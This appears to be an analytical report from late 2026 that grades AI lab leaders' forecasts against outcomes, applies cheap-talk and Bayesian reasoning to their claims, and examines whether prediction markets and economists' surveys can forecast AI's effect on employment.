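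Estimates of the productivity gain from AI vary widely. Amodei said in late 2025 that teams were roughly ten times more productive, while Redwood Research guessed that the gain for engineers was less than twofold. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company suspected that the real gain was somewhat lower. Large gains are hard to achieve because engineers do more than write code. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and AI cuts coding time by 90%, the same work takes 55% as long, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

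### OpenAI's agents, intern and researcher

Altman wrote in a January 2025 blog post that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps instead of only answering a question. Altman gave a deadline, but he said only that this might happen, and he didn't say how many companies would change or by how much.

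On a generous reading, Altman's prediction came true, because agents changed the output of at least one company in 2025. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes agents, had merged a steady amount of code each day from 2021 to 2024, and the amount began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code itself. On a stricter reading, the prediction was too early. Among people at outside organizations who actively used ChatGPT or OpenAI's agent Codex, the share using Codex rose from barely above 0% in August 2025 to about 17% by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). These figures understate the total use of agents because they leave out rival products such as Claude Code. But they suggest that in most workplaces the change Altman described came in 2026, if it has come at all.

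OpenAI's later targets are more specific. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and on September 6 it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded. It used "intern" to mean AI that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days.

That definition makes the goal easier to meet than the job title suggests. It doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed, so a system that completed one multi-day task in ten could arguably qualify. It also allows for human help, which OpenAI's agents often needed. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and graded the result.

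OpenAI also reported in the announcement that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures running time and counts parallel agents separately. It means agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours for every eight hours of human work, but it doesn't measure how much useful research resulted.

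OpenAI published better evidence in November, in a follow-up that is also part of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) series. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
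| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. An intern with these success rates would be very useful for some jobs and would need close supervision in others. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the models alone. The models have improved more than the table shows if researchers now delegate harder work, and less if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at.

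OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the study of how to make AI do what people intend. A rough calculation suggests that the date is possible. Between March and October, the odds of unaided success grew about 2.9-fold for the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold for the longer ones. If the odds kept growing at those rates, both success rates would reach 90% in early 2028. But that projection uses only two data points for each group of tasks, and none of the reported tasks is longer than eight hours. A researcher also has to decide what is worth studying, and in OpenAI's September data high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents did.

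OpenAI could also miss the date on purpose. In July 2026 it paused part of its model training for about two weeks after a security incident involving its agents, and it says it will slow down or stop again if it can't make its systems safe enough. Its chief scientist has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). If OpenAI has no automated researcher in March 2028, anyone grading the prediction will need to know whether the technology fell short or the company chose to slow down.

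### Musk on driverless cars and superintelligence

Musk's predictions have had some of the longest delays. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists six of his statements, more than anyone else's. Four are about cars: a coast-to-coast autonomous drive in 2017, a million robotaxis in 2020, hands-free full self-driving by 2020, and a launch of unsupervised robotaxis in Austin. When the Austin service began in June 2025, Tesla employees still rode in the cars to supervise them. The 2020 forecasts were therefore more than four years too early, and the error is larger if Tesla still hadn't met them when it removed those employees.

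The forecasts about cars are easy to grade because a car either needs a supervisor or it doesn't, but they are a weaker guide to forecasts about software. A coding agent can be useful even if it fails on a third of its tasks, because a programmer can check the results. A driverless car has to be safe on almost every trip, and going from fairly good to nearly perfect can take much longer than becoming fairly good.

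Musk's forecasts about general AI have been less far off, but they are harder to grade. In 2020, by Keenable's account, he expected "vastly smarter" AI within five years. In 2024 he said AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", as quoted by the blogger jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year. jessicata marked this prediction mostly false and noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. It is unclear, for example, whether a system is smarter than a person if it beats most graduate students at mathematics but loses track of a simple errand.

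In 2025 Musk said digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". He defined it as "smarter than any human at anything", presumably meaning at everything. AI hadn't reached that threshold by early December 2026, though his deadline doesn't pass until December 31. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed to finish more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

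Between 2020 and 2025, Elon Musk's target date for superhuman AI moved by only about a year, from 2025 to 2026. His deadlines for driverless cars slipped much further. His 2025 statement, "next year for sure," makes no allowance for delay, though most forecasts of new technology need one.

### A forecast that was too cautious

In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* forecast that AI would be "capable of making very small discoveries" in 2026. OpenAI was "pretty confident" of more significant discoveries in 2028 and beyond, but said it could be wrong.

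A year later, Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a much larger discovery than the very small ones OpenAI had forecast. The mathematician's part in the work doesn't make the forecast right, because the same OpenAI post counts AI as discovering new knowledge if it does so "either autonomously, or by making people more effective".

OpenAI's post said the company was confident of a major discovery by 2028, and an earlier one doesn't contradict that. But anyone who used the post to plan for 2026 would have expected minor results and been at least 13 months behind.

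Aidan McLau erred in the opposite direction on nearly the same question. In 2024, he gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, and the first AI-assisted solution came about eleven months after his deadline, from a different company's model. At the end of 2025, two people reading these forecasts could have reached opposite conclusions about whether the industry exaggerates.

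### Forecasts that are still open

Zuckerberg's prediction was narrow but can be mistaken for a broad one. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code "going toward these efforts", meaning Meta's work on its own coding agents. He excluded autocomplete, the older tools that finish a line as a programmer types. Meta doesn't appear to have published a figure for that project, and a statistic for all of Meta's code, or for all software companies, wouldn't show whether he was right.

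Hassabis has longer timelines than most of his rivals. At Davos in January 2026, he gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). He thought AI was advancing quickly in coding and mathematics but that progress in the natural sciences would be harder. On the same panel, Amodei stood by his view that AI could perform at the level of Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027.

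The Riemann proof doesn't settle the disagreement between them, because it doesn't meet the test for AGI that Hassabis proposed in 2025. He said a system would have to come up with its own scientific hypotheses, such as "a new Riemann hypothesis", and that proving existing ones wouldn't be enough. He thought a system that could do this was three to five years away.

Amodei's forecast of Nobel-level AI has no single deadline. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said it would take two, three or "maybe four" years, with "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence". A statement from his company that year expected such systems "in late 2026 or early 2027". The deadline could be anywhere from early 2027 to March 2029, depending on which version is used. The company's threshold is also lower than "Nobel-level" suggests. As one of jessicata's readers pointed out, it requires AI to handle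 complex tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, while discoveries that win a Nobel Prize usually take years.

Some predictions cannot be graded fairly. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2026 AI could act over "infinitely long time horizons", which no test can confirm. Altman's view that AGI will "probably" arrive during the current US president's term has a clear deadline, in January 2029, but people could argue indefinitely about whether a given system counts as AGI.

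### How scorecards select their evidence

Keenable lists 44 failed predictions by 30 people, all with deadlines that had passed by late August 2026. Because the list includes only failures, it can't show how often anyone is right. Musk's six entries might reflect poor judgement, a habit of making many predictions, or both.

Keenable also found that 42 of the 44 errors were too optimistic. Some of that imbalance comes from searching for missed deadlines, which excludes events that arrived early. OpenAI's forecast about discoveries, for example, was clearly off but wouldn't count as a missed deadline. Short-range forecasts are also asymmetric, because someone who expects an event in six months can be at most six months too cautious but can be too optimistic by any number of years.

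A list of predictions can omit the qualifications in the original remarks. Keenable treats Amodei's "we may be" as a twelve-month deadline for AI to write essentially all code. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave probabilities for a range of dates, but Keenable grades only the early end of that range. Keenable acknowledges that such entries are open to dispute.

jessicata's collection is broader, because it includes successes and people who doubt AI. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that it grades, eight overestimated AI, one underestimated it, one was right and one was partly right. Only two of the 11 came from lab leaders, though, and jessicata prefers specific near-term predictions. People who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make those.

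Company leaders, by contrast, tend to cite predictions that came true. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that his group had foreseen in 2019 that within five years AI models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. He offered this as a reason to believe his next forecast. The earlier predictions did come true, but he chose them after the fact and didn't mention any that had failed.

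Even a complete list of predictions can mislead if someone checks it too soon. A prediction that something will happen by a given date can come true early but can't fail until the date passes, so before the first deadline every settled prediction is a success. Recording predictions when people make them and grading each one at its deadline, as forecasting tournaments do, avoids this problem.

Harsh grading can also discourage leaders from making specific predictions, because vague ones such as "the pace will surprise people" are never counted as failures. Redwood Research worried that its criticism of Amodei would have this effect on executives, and it called for more forecasts about the next 3 to 12 months with clear criteria.

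### How large were the errors?

Almost all of the leaders' failed predictions were right about the direction of change. AI took over most coding at Anthropic, and driverless cars improved. But a short-range forecast is useful mainly for its timing, so being right about the direction is a weak defence. Many people in 2025 expected AI to write more code, and Amodei's distinctive claim was that it would write 90% of code within six months.

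Lab leaders usually predicted capabilities too early, while the experts and superforecasters in formal surveys usually predicted them too late. The surveys' errors can look larger when measured in months. The LEAP experts' median forecast for hard programming problems was about five years too late, while Amodei's prediction about Anthropic's code was off by 8 to 12 months. But LEAP's respondents were forecasting much further ahead, so their forecasts could be too late by more, and the programming test was small.

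Comparing probabilities is fairer. Redwood Research suggested that Amodei's words implied about a 65% chance that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, and so about a 35% chance that it wouldn't, which is what happened. The table compares the score for that prediction, where lower is better, with scores for the 2022 tournament's forecasts of whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The last row treats Musk's "for sure" as 99% and assumes that superintelligence doesn't arrive by December 31.

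| Forecast | Probability given to the outcome | Squared error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2025 | 35% | 0.42 | 1.05 |
| Tournament experts, Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| Tournament superforecasters, Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| Musk, superintelligence by the end of 2026 | 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |

On these numbers, Amodei's overestimate was a smaller mistake than the tournament's underestimate. That result depends on reading "I think we'll be there" as 65%. If it meant 90%, his squared error would be 0.81 and his logarithmic score 2.30, close to the experts'. The result also depends on grading him on Anthropic's code, where he did best. Amodei was also forecasting six months ahead about work he could observe inside his own company, while the tournament's participants were forecasting much further ahead.

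## How much should a lab leader's statement change a forecast?

Lab leaders see unreleased models and internal measurements, but they also gain money, staff and influence when people believe them.

Lab leaders have an information advantage, but it is limited to their own company's work and to short-term forecasts. A leader who forecasts the next six months is partly describing models that already exist inside the company. A five-year forecast has no such basis, and leaders can't see their rivals' unreleased work when making either forecast.

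### What leaders gain from being believed

Most commercial motives favour bold claims. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that wants to build AI that improves itself. Bold claims may also help labs hire, since many researchers want to work where they expect the next breakthrough. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, to lead OpenAI's work on self-improving AI.

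A stock listing increases the financial stakes of a lab leader's statements. In early November 2026, traders in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave about a 65% chance that Anthropic would be worth $1.5 to $1.75 trillion when it listed. At $1.5 trillion, a remark that raised the company's value by 1% would be worth $15 billion to its shareholders.

Lab leaders also have reasons to be cautious in what they say. Customers may put off buying today's model if they hear that a much better one is coming. A company that fears new rules has a reason to make its technology sound manageable, although one that wants rules, perhaps because smaller rivals would struggle to comply, has a reason to stress how soon powerful AI will arrive. Many labs have also promised stronger safeguards once their models reach certain capabilities, so they have a reason to conclude that a model hasn't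 reached that point yet. Leaders who care about their reputation have a reason to be accurate, but only if somebody checks their claims.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on the audience. Discounting a lab leader's statement to a regulator as hype would be a mistake.

### Cheap talk

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a biased expert can tell a listener when the expert faces no penalty for lying and the listener can't check. Economists call statements made under these conditions cheap talk.

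Suppose next year's AI progress will fall somewhere between 0 and 100 on some scale, with every value equally likely. A leader knows the value and wants the public to believe a figure 10 points higher. If people took exact figures at face value, a leader who knew the value was 42 would say 52, so people would learn to ignore exact figures. Vaguer messages can still convey information. In the most informative outcome of the model, the leader says "modest" if the value is below 30 and "large" if it is above, and listeners then estimate 15 or 65. A leader who knows the value is 30 wants people to believe 40, which is equally far from both estimates, so the leader gains nothing by switching messages.

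"Modest" narrows the possibilities to a 30-point range, and "large" to a 70-point range. If the leader wanted people's estimates to be 25 or more points too high, people would learn nothing from anything the leader said.

Listeners in this model know how biased the speaker is, whereas the public has to guess a lab leader's bias. But leaders usually speak to several groups at once, which can keep them honest because a claim that excites investors may alarm regulators. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a second audience can make a speaker more credible to the first.

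### Updating on a remark

The same asymmetry appears in a simple calculation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will gain some capability within a year. A leader would say "within a year" with probability 0.8 if that is true and 0.6 if it isn't. After hearing the remark, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 25%

If the same leader says "not within a year", the chance is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 11%

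The bold remark raises the forecast by five percentage points, and the cautious one lowers it by nine. The cautious remark is more informative because this leader rarely makes it, and is half as likely to make it if the capability is coming as if it isn't.

The probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 are assumptions, and a speaker's record can help in choosing them. For someone who has promised the same breakthrough nearly every year, as Musk did with driverless cars, 0.95 and 0.9 might be more realistic. If he said "within a year", the chance would then rise from 20% to only 21%, but if he said "not within a year", it would still fall to 11%.

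Repeated statements from the same leader add very little evidence. Treating ten interviews with the first leader as independent evidence would raise the chance from 20% to 82%. If the leader is repeating one opinion, the chance should still be about 25%. Statements from colleagues who share the same data and employer aren't independent either.

### Do leaders say the same things in private?

One counterargument, which has some support, is that lab leaders mean what they say, because they said it in private and before they had products to sell. Altman wrote in a February 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. In a private email to Musk that May, he wrote that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI. According to OpenAI's (2024) timeline, the group had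 concluded by early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing. The industry's later spending is consistent with that belief.

But private statements can also serve the speaker's interests. Altman's email went on to ask Musk, who later became a donor, what he thought of starting a large AI project. OpenAI published its timeline during a legal fight with Musk and chose what to include.

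Other documents show a gap between what the founders said in private and what they wanted to say in public. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. In an email quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He promised to cover any shortfall, so the figure had some backing. Musk eventually gave the non-profit under $45 million and other donors gave a little over $90 million, which together is roughly a seventh of the $1 billion.

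PC Gamer quotes Brockman as writing in 2017 that the founders couldn't say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they changed the company's form three months later "then it was a lie". He was warning against making a false promise. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reports that Brockman called the non-profit mission "a lie". If that refers to the same passage, it leaves out his condition.

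These documents suggest that the founders sincerely believed AI would be powerful and expensive, but were more calculating about money and corporate structure. None of the examples is a dated forecast of a capability, so they don't show whether a leader who says "within a year" privately expects it to take three years.

Sincerity also helps less than it seems to. Suppose a leader never lies but is optimistic, and would say something will happen "within a year" 80% of the time when it will and 40% of the time when it won't. Hearing the leader say so should then raise a 20% estimate to 33%.

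### How accurate are managers in other industries?

Finance researchers have studied executives' forecasts for decades and found a lot of sincere overconfidence. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from senior US finance executives. The executives gave ranges that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but only 36% of them did. The executives were also too sure about their own firms' prospects. In the AI Digest's survey, by comparison, 81% of respondents' ranges for benchmark scores contained the actual score.

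*The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts* (Hutton, Miller and Skinner, 2003) found that bad-news earnings forecasts moved share prices whether or not managers explained them. Good-news forecasts moved prices only when managers added predictions that investors could later check, such as a sales figure. A lab leader could similarly make a bold claim more credible by naming a benchmark, a score and the month they expect a model to reach it.

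Jonathan Rogers and Phillip Stocken also found in *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (2005) that managers' incentives affect their forecasts more when misleading forecasts are harder for investors to detect. Incentives may therefore have a particularly strong effect on lab leaders' claims about AGI or superintelligence, which have no agreed test.

Inside knowledge does help in forecasting what a company controls. In *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (2012), Hutton, Lian Fen Lee and Susan Shu compared managers' earnings forecasts with those of outside analysts. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on their own decisions, which outsiders couldn't easily anticipate, and analysts were more accurate when earnings followed the wider economy. By analogy, a lab leader should be good at forecasting the company's next model but no better than an economist at forecasting unemployment.

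The comparison probably makes lab leaders look more reliable than they are. Public companies report earnings every quarter under accounting rules, so their managers get quick and clear feedback on their forecasts. A lab leader who predicts that AI will be "smarter than any human" doesn't get feedback that is quick or clear.

### What US law punishes

US securities law mostly punishes lies about present facts and beliefs, not predictions that turn out wrong. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over a public company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Courts usually dismiss claims over vague optimism, which they call puffery.

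That protection has gaps that matter for AI companies. It covers only companies that already file public reports, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. It also doesn't stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, from bringing a case. Fraud law still applies when a private company sells shares.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in an offering document isn't a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But an opinion can be illegal if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if leaving out facts about its basis makes it misleading.

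Amodei's "I think we'll be there in three to six months" would therefore be very hard to punish. Anthropic's statement in its listing documents that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September is different because it describes something that has already happened. If a material fact in such a document is false, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

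Securities law also limits how a company can promote itself around the time of a stock market listing. A leader who stops talking about future models in those months may be following a lawyer's advice, so the silence is weak evidence about the technology.

### Spending as evidence

A claim is more credible if the speaker would lose more by making it when it is false than when it is true, an idea Michael Spence developed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). AI companies' large investments seem to pass this test. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $44.9 billion on capital projects in one quarter of 2026 and expected to spend as much as $205 billion over the year, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. Alphabet's quarterly free cash flow turned negative for the first time. Anthropic's computing commitments total nearly $900 billion, according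 to Polymarket's summary. That is about 13 years of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

Efrati reported in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps build better AI, a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending. Sekhon also said that AI revenue doesn't yet sustain that spending. Executives seldom volunteer such admissions, so this one deserves more weight than his optimism about the technology.

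An investment is weaker evidence of what a company believes about AI if it would be worth much of its cost even if that belief were wrong. Suppose a company can spend $10 billion on data centres that will be worth $15 billion if AI learns to improve itself and $2 billion if it doesn't. The investment makes sense only if the company puts the chance of self-improvement above 62%. If ordinary cloud customers would make the data centres worth $9 billion even without self-improvement, the investment makes sense at any chance above 17%. Google Cloud's revenue had grown 82%, and its order backlog exceeded $500 billion, so Alphabet's case looks more like the second. A company may also spend because it is afraid of falling behind, or because its leaders are sincerely wrong.

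### Ranking the evidence

The table gives rough estimates of how much four kinds of statement should change a forecast that starts at 20%, such as the chance that AI will do most of a lab's research within two years. The probabilities are illustrative judgments, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| Kind of evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | If it is false | 20% becomes |
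|---|---|---|---|
| Measured internal result, with its method | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Dated commitment | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| Spending | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| General remark | 90% | 80% | 22% |

A measured result should change a forecast the most, because outsiders can look for flaws in the method and compare the figure with later ones. OpenAI's success rates for its research agents are a good example, and they are more credible because the company included a poor one, 25% for writing the code that serves models. Companies still choose which measurements to publish, so a figure they publish once and never update deserves less trust.

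A dated commitment, such as OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028, puts some of the lab's reputation at risk. It is stronger evidence than spending because it concerns one capability, while data centres have many uses. Announced spending should count for less than money already spent.

Remarks such as Sekhon's that there are already "the makings of RSI" should change a forecast least. In January 2026, Hassabis said that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning after their training ends, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). That shows a research interest, but he would probably have said it whether the work was going well or badly.

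### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind gave two different impressions, within two months, of how much AI was contributing to its progress. In October 2026, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. On November 29, the Financial Times published an interview in which the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

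Both statements could be true. Suppose each new gain in capability takes 20% more research than the last, the number of researchers stays the same, and AI makes each of them 20% more productive. Progress then continues at its old pace instead of slowing by a sixth, so AI is a major factor even though progress has not accelerated.

The term "recursive self-improvement" also covers very different claims. The News International uses it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, which Google already does, while The Next Web uses it for AI that produces better successors without human involvement. Ten days before the interview appeared, Kavukcuoglu said on DeepMind's podcast that agents controlled some of the computing used to develop future Gemini models, but that the lab was still far from the full cycle (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*,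 2026). His view on autonomy is therefore close to the safety report's.

Google's explanation for the recent gains seems to differ from Kavukcuoglu's. Decrypt reported in October that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that Google credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. Kavukcuoglu gave AI a leading role. All three could have contributed, but Google hasn't said how much of the improvement came from automated research.

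Outside tests confirm the gains. Argon scored 53 on a general index of AI ability, 23 points above Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash range, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so Google was catching up, which is usually easier than leading. The faster releases are weaker evidence because the four Gemini 4 models Google launched in five weeks belong to one family, and Argon was its first model above the Flash range in more than seven months.

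The report's figures on code support its finding that research as a whole did not speed up significantly. The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

Kavukcuoglu had led the lab since August and had a motive to exaggerate, because a company spending up to $205 billion benefits if investors think its AI is improving itself. The report may be biased in the other direction, since a finding of rapid acceleration could oblige Google to adopt stricter safeguards. But the report is the better evidence because it is 217 pages long and supports its conclusion with measurements.

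Suppose a reader starts with a 50% chance that AI has substantially accelerated Google's research. If Google would publish a finding of no significant acceleration 15% of the time when AI has had that effect and 80% of the time when it hasn't, the finding lowers the chance to 16%. If Kavukcuoglu would call AI a major factor 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, his interview raises it to 22%. A somewhat higher figure would be reasonable, because the code data stop in September and the interview came two months later. If Google's next safety report repeats the measurements and finds a faster rate, that should change the estimate far more than another interview would.

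## Can markets and economists' surveys forecast AI's effect on jobs?

Prediction markets are about as good as professional economists at forecasting the next official unemployment rate. There is no comparable evidence that markets can forecast AI's effect on employment over two years, and very few contracts cover it. Economists' surveys do cover it, but most of the answers are about 2030 or later.

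### Forecasting the next official figure

*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) tested Kalshi's prices against official US data published since 2022. Kalshi has offered contracts on the unemployment rate since July 2021 and, since March 2023, on payrolls, the monthly count of jobs that employers add or cut.

Each contract covers one threshold, so the difference in price between adjacent thresholds gives the probability of each value. In March 2026, the payouts in Kalshi's *Employment* list implied a 78% chance that the month's unemployment rate would be above 4.4% and a 45% chance that it would be above 4.5%, which means a 33% chance of exactly 4.5%. A separate Kalshi contract on exactly 4.5% implied 28%. The five-point gap isn't surprising, because traders had put only about $6,400 into the first set of contracts and $3,900 into the second.

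Diercks and his co-authors turned each set of prices into a probability distribution, then used its mean, median and mode (the most likely value) as forecasts. They compared these with the Bloomberg consensus, which summarizes economists' forecasts shortly before each release. The table gives the average error on the day of release, in percentage points. Core inflation leaves out food and energy.

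| Forecast | Unemployment rate | Headline inflation | Core inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg consensus | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.070 |
| Kalshi mean | 0.117 | 0.069 | 0.070 |
| Kalshi median | 0.107 | 0.063 | 0.080 |
| Kalshi mode | 0.107 | 0.063 | 0.070 |

For unemployment, the difference in accuracy between the market and the economists is far too small to matter. Both typically missed by about 0.1 percentage points, the smallest change the published rate can show. Kalshi's median and mode beat the economists' consensus on headline inflation, but the improvement was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. The paper doesn't report errors for payrolls or compare the unemployment forecasts with a no-change baseline.

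Kalshi's main advantage is that its forecasts are available earlier and change with the news. Diercks and colleagues followed its unemployment forecasts from 50 days before each release and its interest-rate forecasts from 160 days before. About 150 days ahead, the interest-rate forecasts were roughly as accurate as a survey of professionals by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

Low unemployment rates occurred somewhat more often than market prices implied, both in prices on the day of release and in those from 28 days earlier. Traders may have paid extra for insurance against a weak economy, or they may have been too pessimistic in those years.

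None of this evidence tests a two-year forecast. Next month's unemployment rate is usually close to this month's, and traders find out within weeks whether they were right. A two-year forecast of AI's effect on jobs also has to account for how widely AI is adopted and what happens in the rest of the economy.

Forecasting the unemployment rate even one year ahead is much harder than forecasting it one month ahead. According to Calculated Risk's *Question 3 for 2026* (2026), the rate rose from 4.2% in November 2024 to 4.6% in November 2025, and the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee expected it to be 4.3% to 4.4% in the last quarter of 2026. HRD America reported in December that the rate for November 2026 was 4.0%. If the quarter's average is close to that, the committee's error will be three or four times Kalshi's usual error on release day.

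### Why one price fits several beliefs about AI

Kalshi's unemployment contracts pay out based on the overall unemployment rate, regardless of what changed it. Interest rates affect that rate by changing how much firms hire, and immigration and retirement affect it by changing how many people look for work.

A contract on the unemployment rate doesn't isolate AI's effect on jobs. Suppose the US labour force is 170 million people and 7.3 million of them are unemployed, a rate of 4.3%. AI then replaces 850,000 workers. If they all look for work and find none, the rate rises to 4.8%. If lower interest rates lead other firms to hire 850,000 people, the rate stays at 4.3%. It also stays at 4.3% if the 850,000 give up looking, because they no longer count as unemployed. A contract on a rate above 4.5% would pay only in the first case, although AI replaced the same number of people in all three.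 It would also pay in a mild recession that had nothing to do with AI.

The same problem arises when inferring traders' beliefs from a price. On June 2, 2026, Kalshi's contract on unemployment going above 5% during the year implied a 27% chance, according to ClearMarket, a site that tracks prediction markets. One trader might reach 27% by giving a recession a 30% chance, expecting unemployment to pass 5% in nine recessions out of ten, and ignoring AI. Another might expect the same effect from a recession but give one only a 10% chance, and think that without a recession there is a 20% chance of AI pushing the rate above 5%. That gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2, also 27%, so the same price is consistent with believing that AI has no chance of causing the rise or an 18% chance.

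Changes in the price are just as ambiguous. The same contract had implied about 51% in March. The price may have fallen since then because traders became less worried about AI, or because they became less worried about a recession. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because the rate had fewer months left to pass 5%.

Hardly anyone trades contracts on extreme unemployment, which limits their use as a measure of fears about AI. ClearMarket's figures showed a 0.2% chance of unemployment reaching 17% and a 1.5% chance of it reaching 20%, though the rate can't reach 20% without reaching 17%. The dollar amounts listed beside the two contracts were $8 and $48. With more trading, such contracts might be a better measure than those on lower rates, since ordinary recessions rarely push unemployment into double figures.

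Missing data can also affect how a contract settles. Under Kalshi's terms, if no data are available when an unemployment contract expires, it settles on the last month with data.

### Questions that come closer to AI

Some forecasts cover the workers AI is most likely to affect. These forecasts bear more directly on AI's effect on jobs, but each has its own measurement problems.

The busiest market on Kalshi's employment page in March was on whether tech layoffs would be higher in 2026 than in 2025. It had $937,000 in volume, more than twice as much as the contracts on how high unemployment would get, and implied a 70% chance of an increase. A count of layoffs leaves out hiring, so it can rise while employment in the industry grows. Tech companies also cut staff because sales are weak or because they hired too many people earlier. Counting only layoffs that employers attribute to AI would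 help, but employers choose which reasons to give. Blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to poor sales, while a company worried about its reputation may prefer not to mention AI.

Unemployment within an exposed occupation avoids some of these problems, if an official figure exists. Manifold's users bet on whether unemployment among US software engineers would pass 6% by the end of September 2025, and in July they gave it a 26% chance. But the government doesn't publish a monthly rate for software developers alone. The closest series, for all computer and mathematical occupations, stood at 3.9% that September, according to a report written by Claude and posted under Manifold's question *Will the unemployment rate for software engineers exceed 6%*. Job titles can also change. The creator of a related question promised to keep counting people who make software even if they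 start calling themselves prompt engineers, but an official series might not.

A market that asks directly about AI's effect on unemployment is hard to settle because its rule must establish whether AI was the cause. Manifold's *When will the US unemployment rate (U3 or U6) increase* asks when AI will raise unemployment by at least 3%, and traders at one point gave a 20% chance that this would happen from 2025 to 2029. The rule requires a rise "directly attributable to AI", but accepts any credible poll in which most economists, or the largest group of them, call AI a major contributor. AI could be a major contributor to a rise caused mostly by a recession. It is also unclear whether 3% means three percentage points. Read literally, a 3% increase would raise a 4.3% rate only to about 4.4%.

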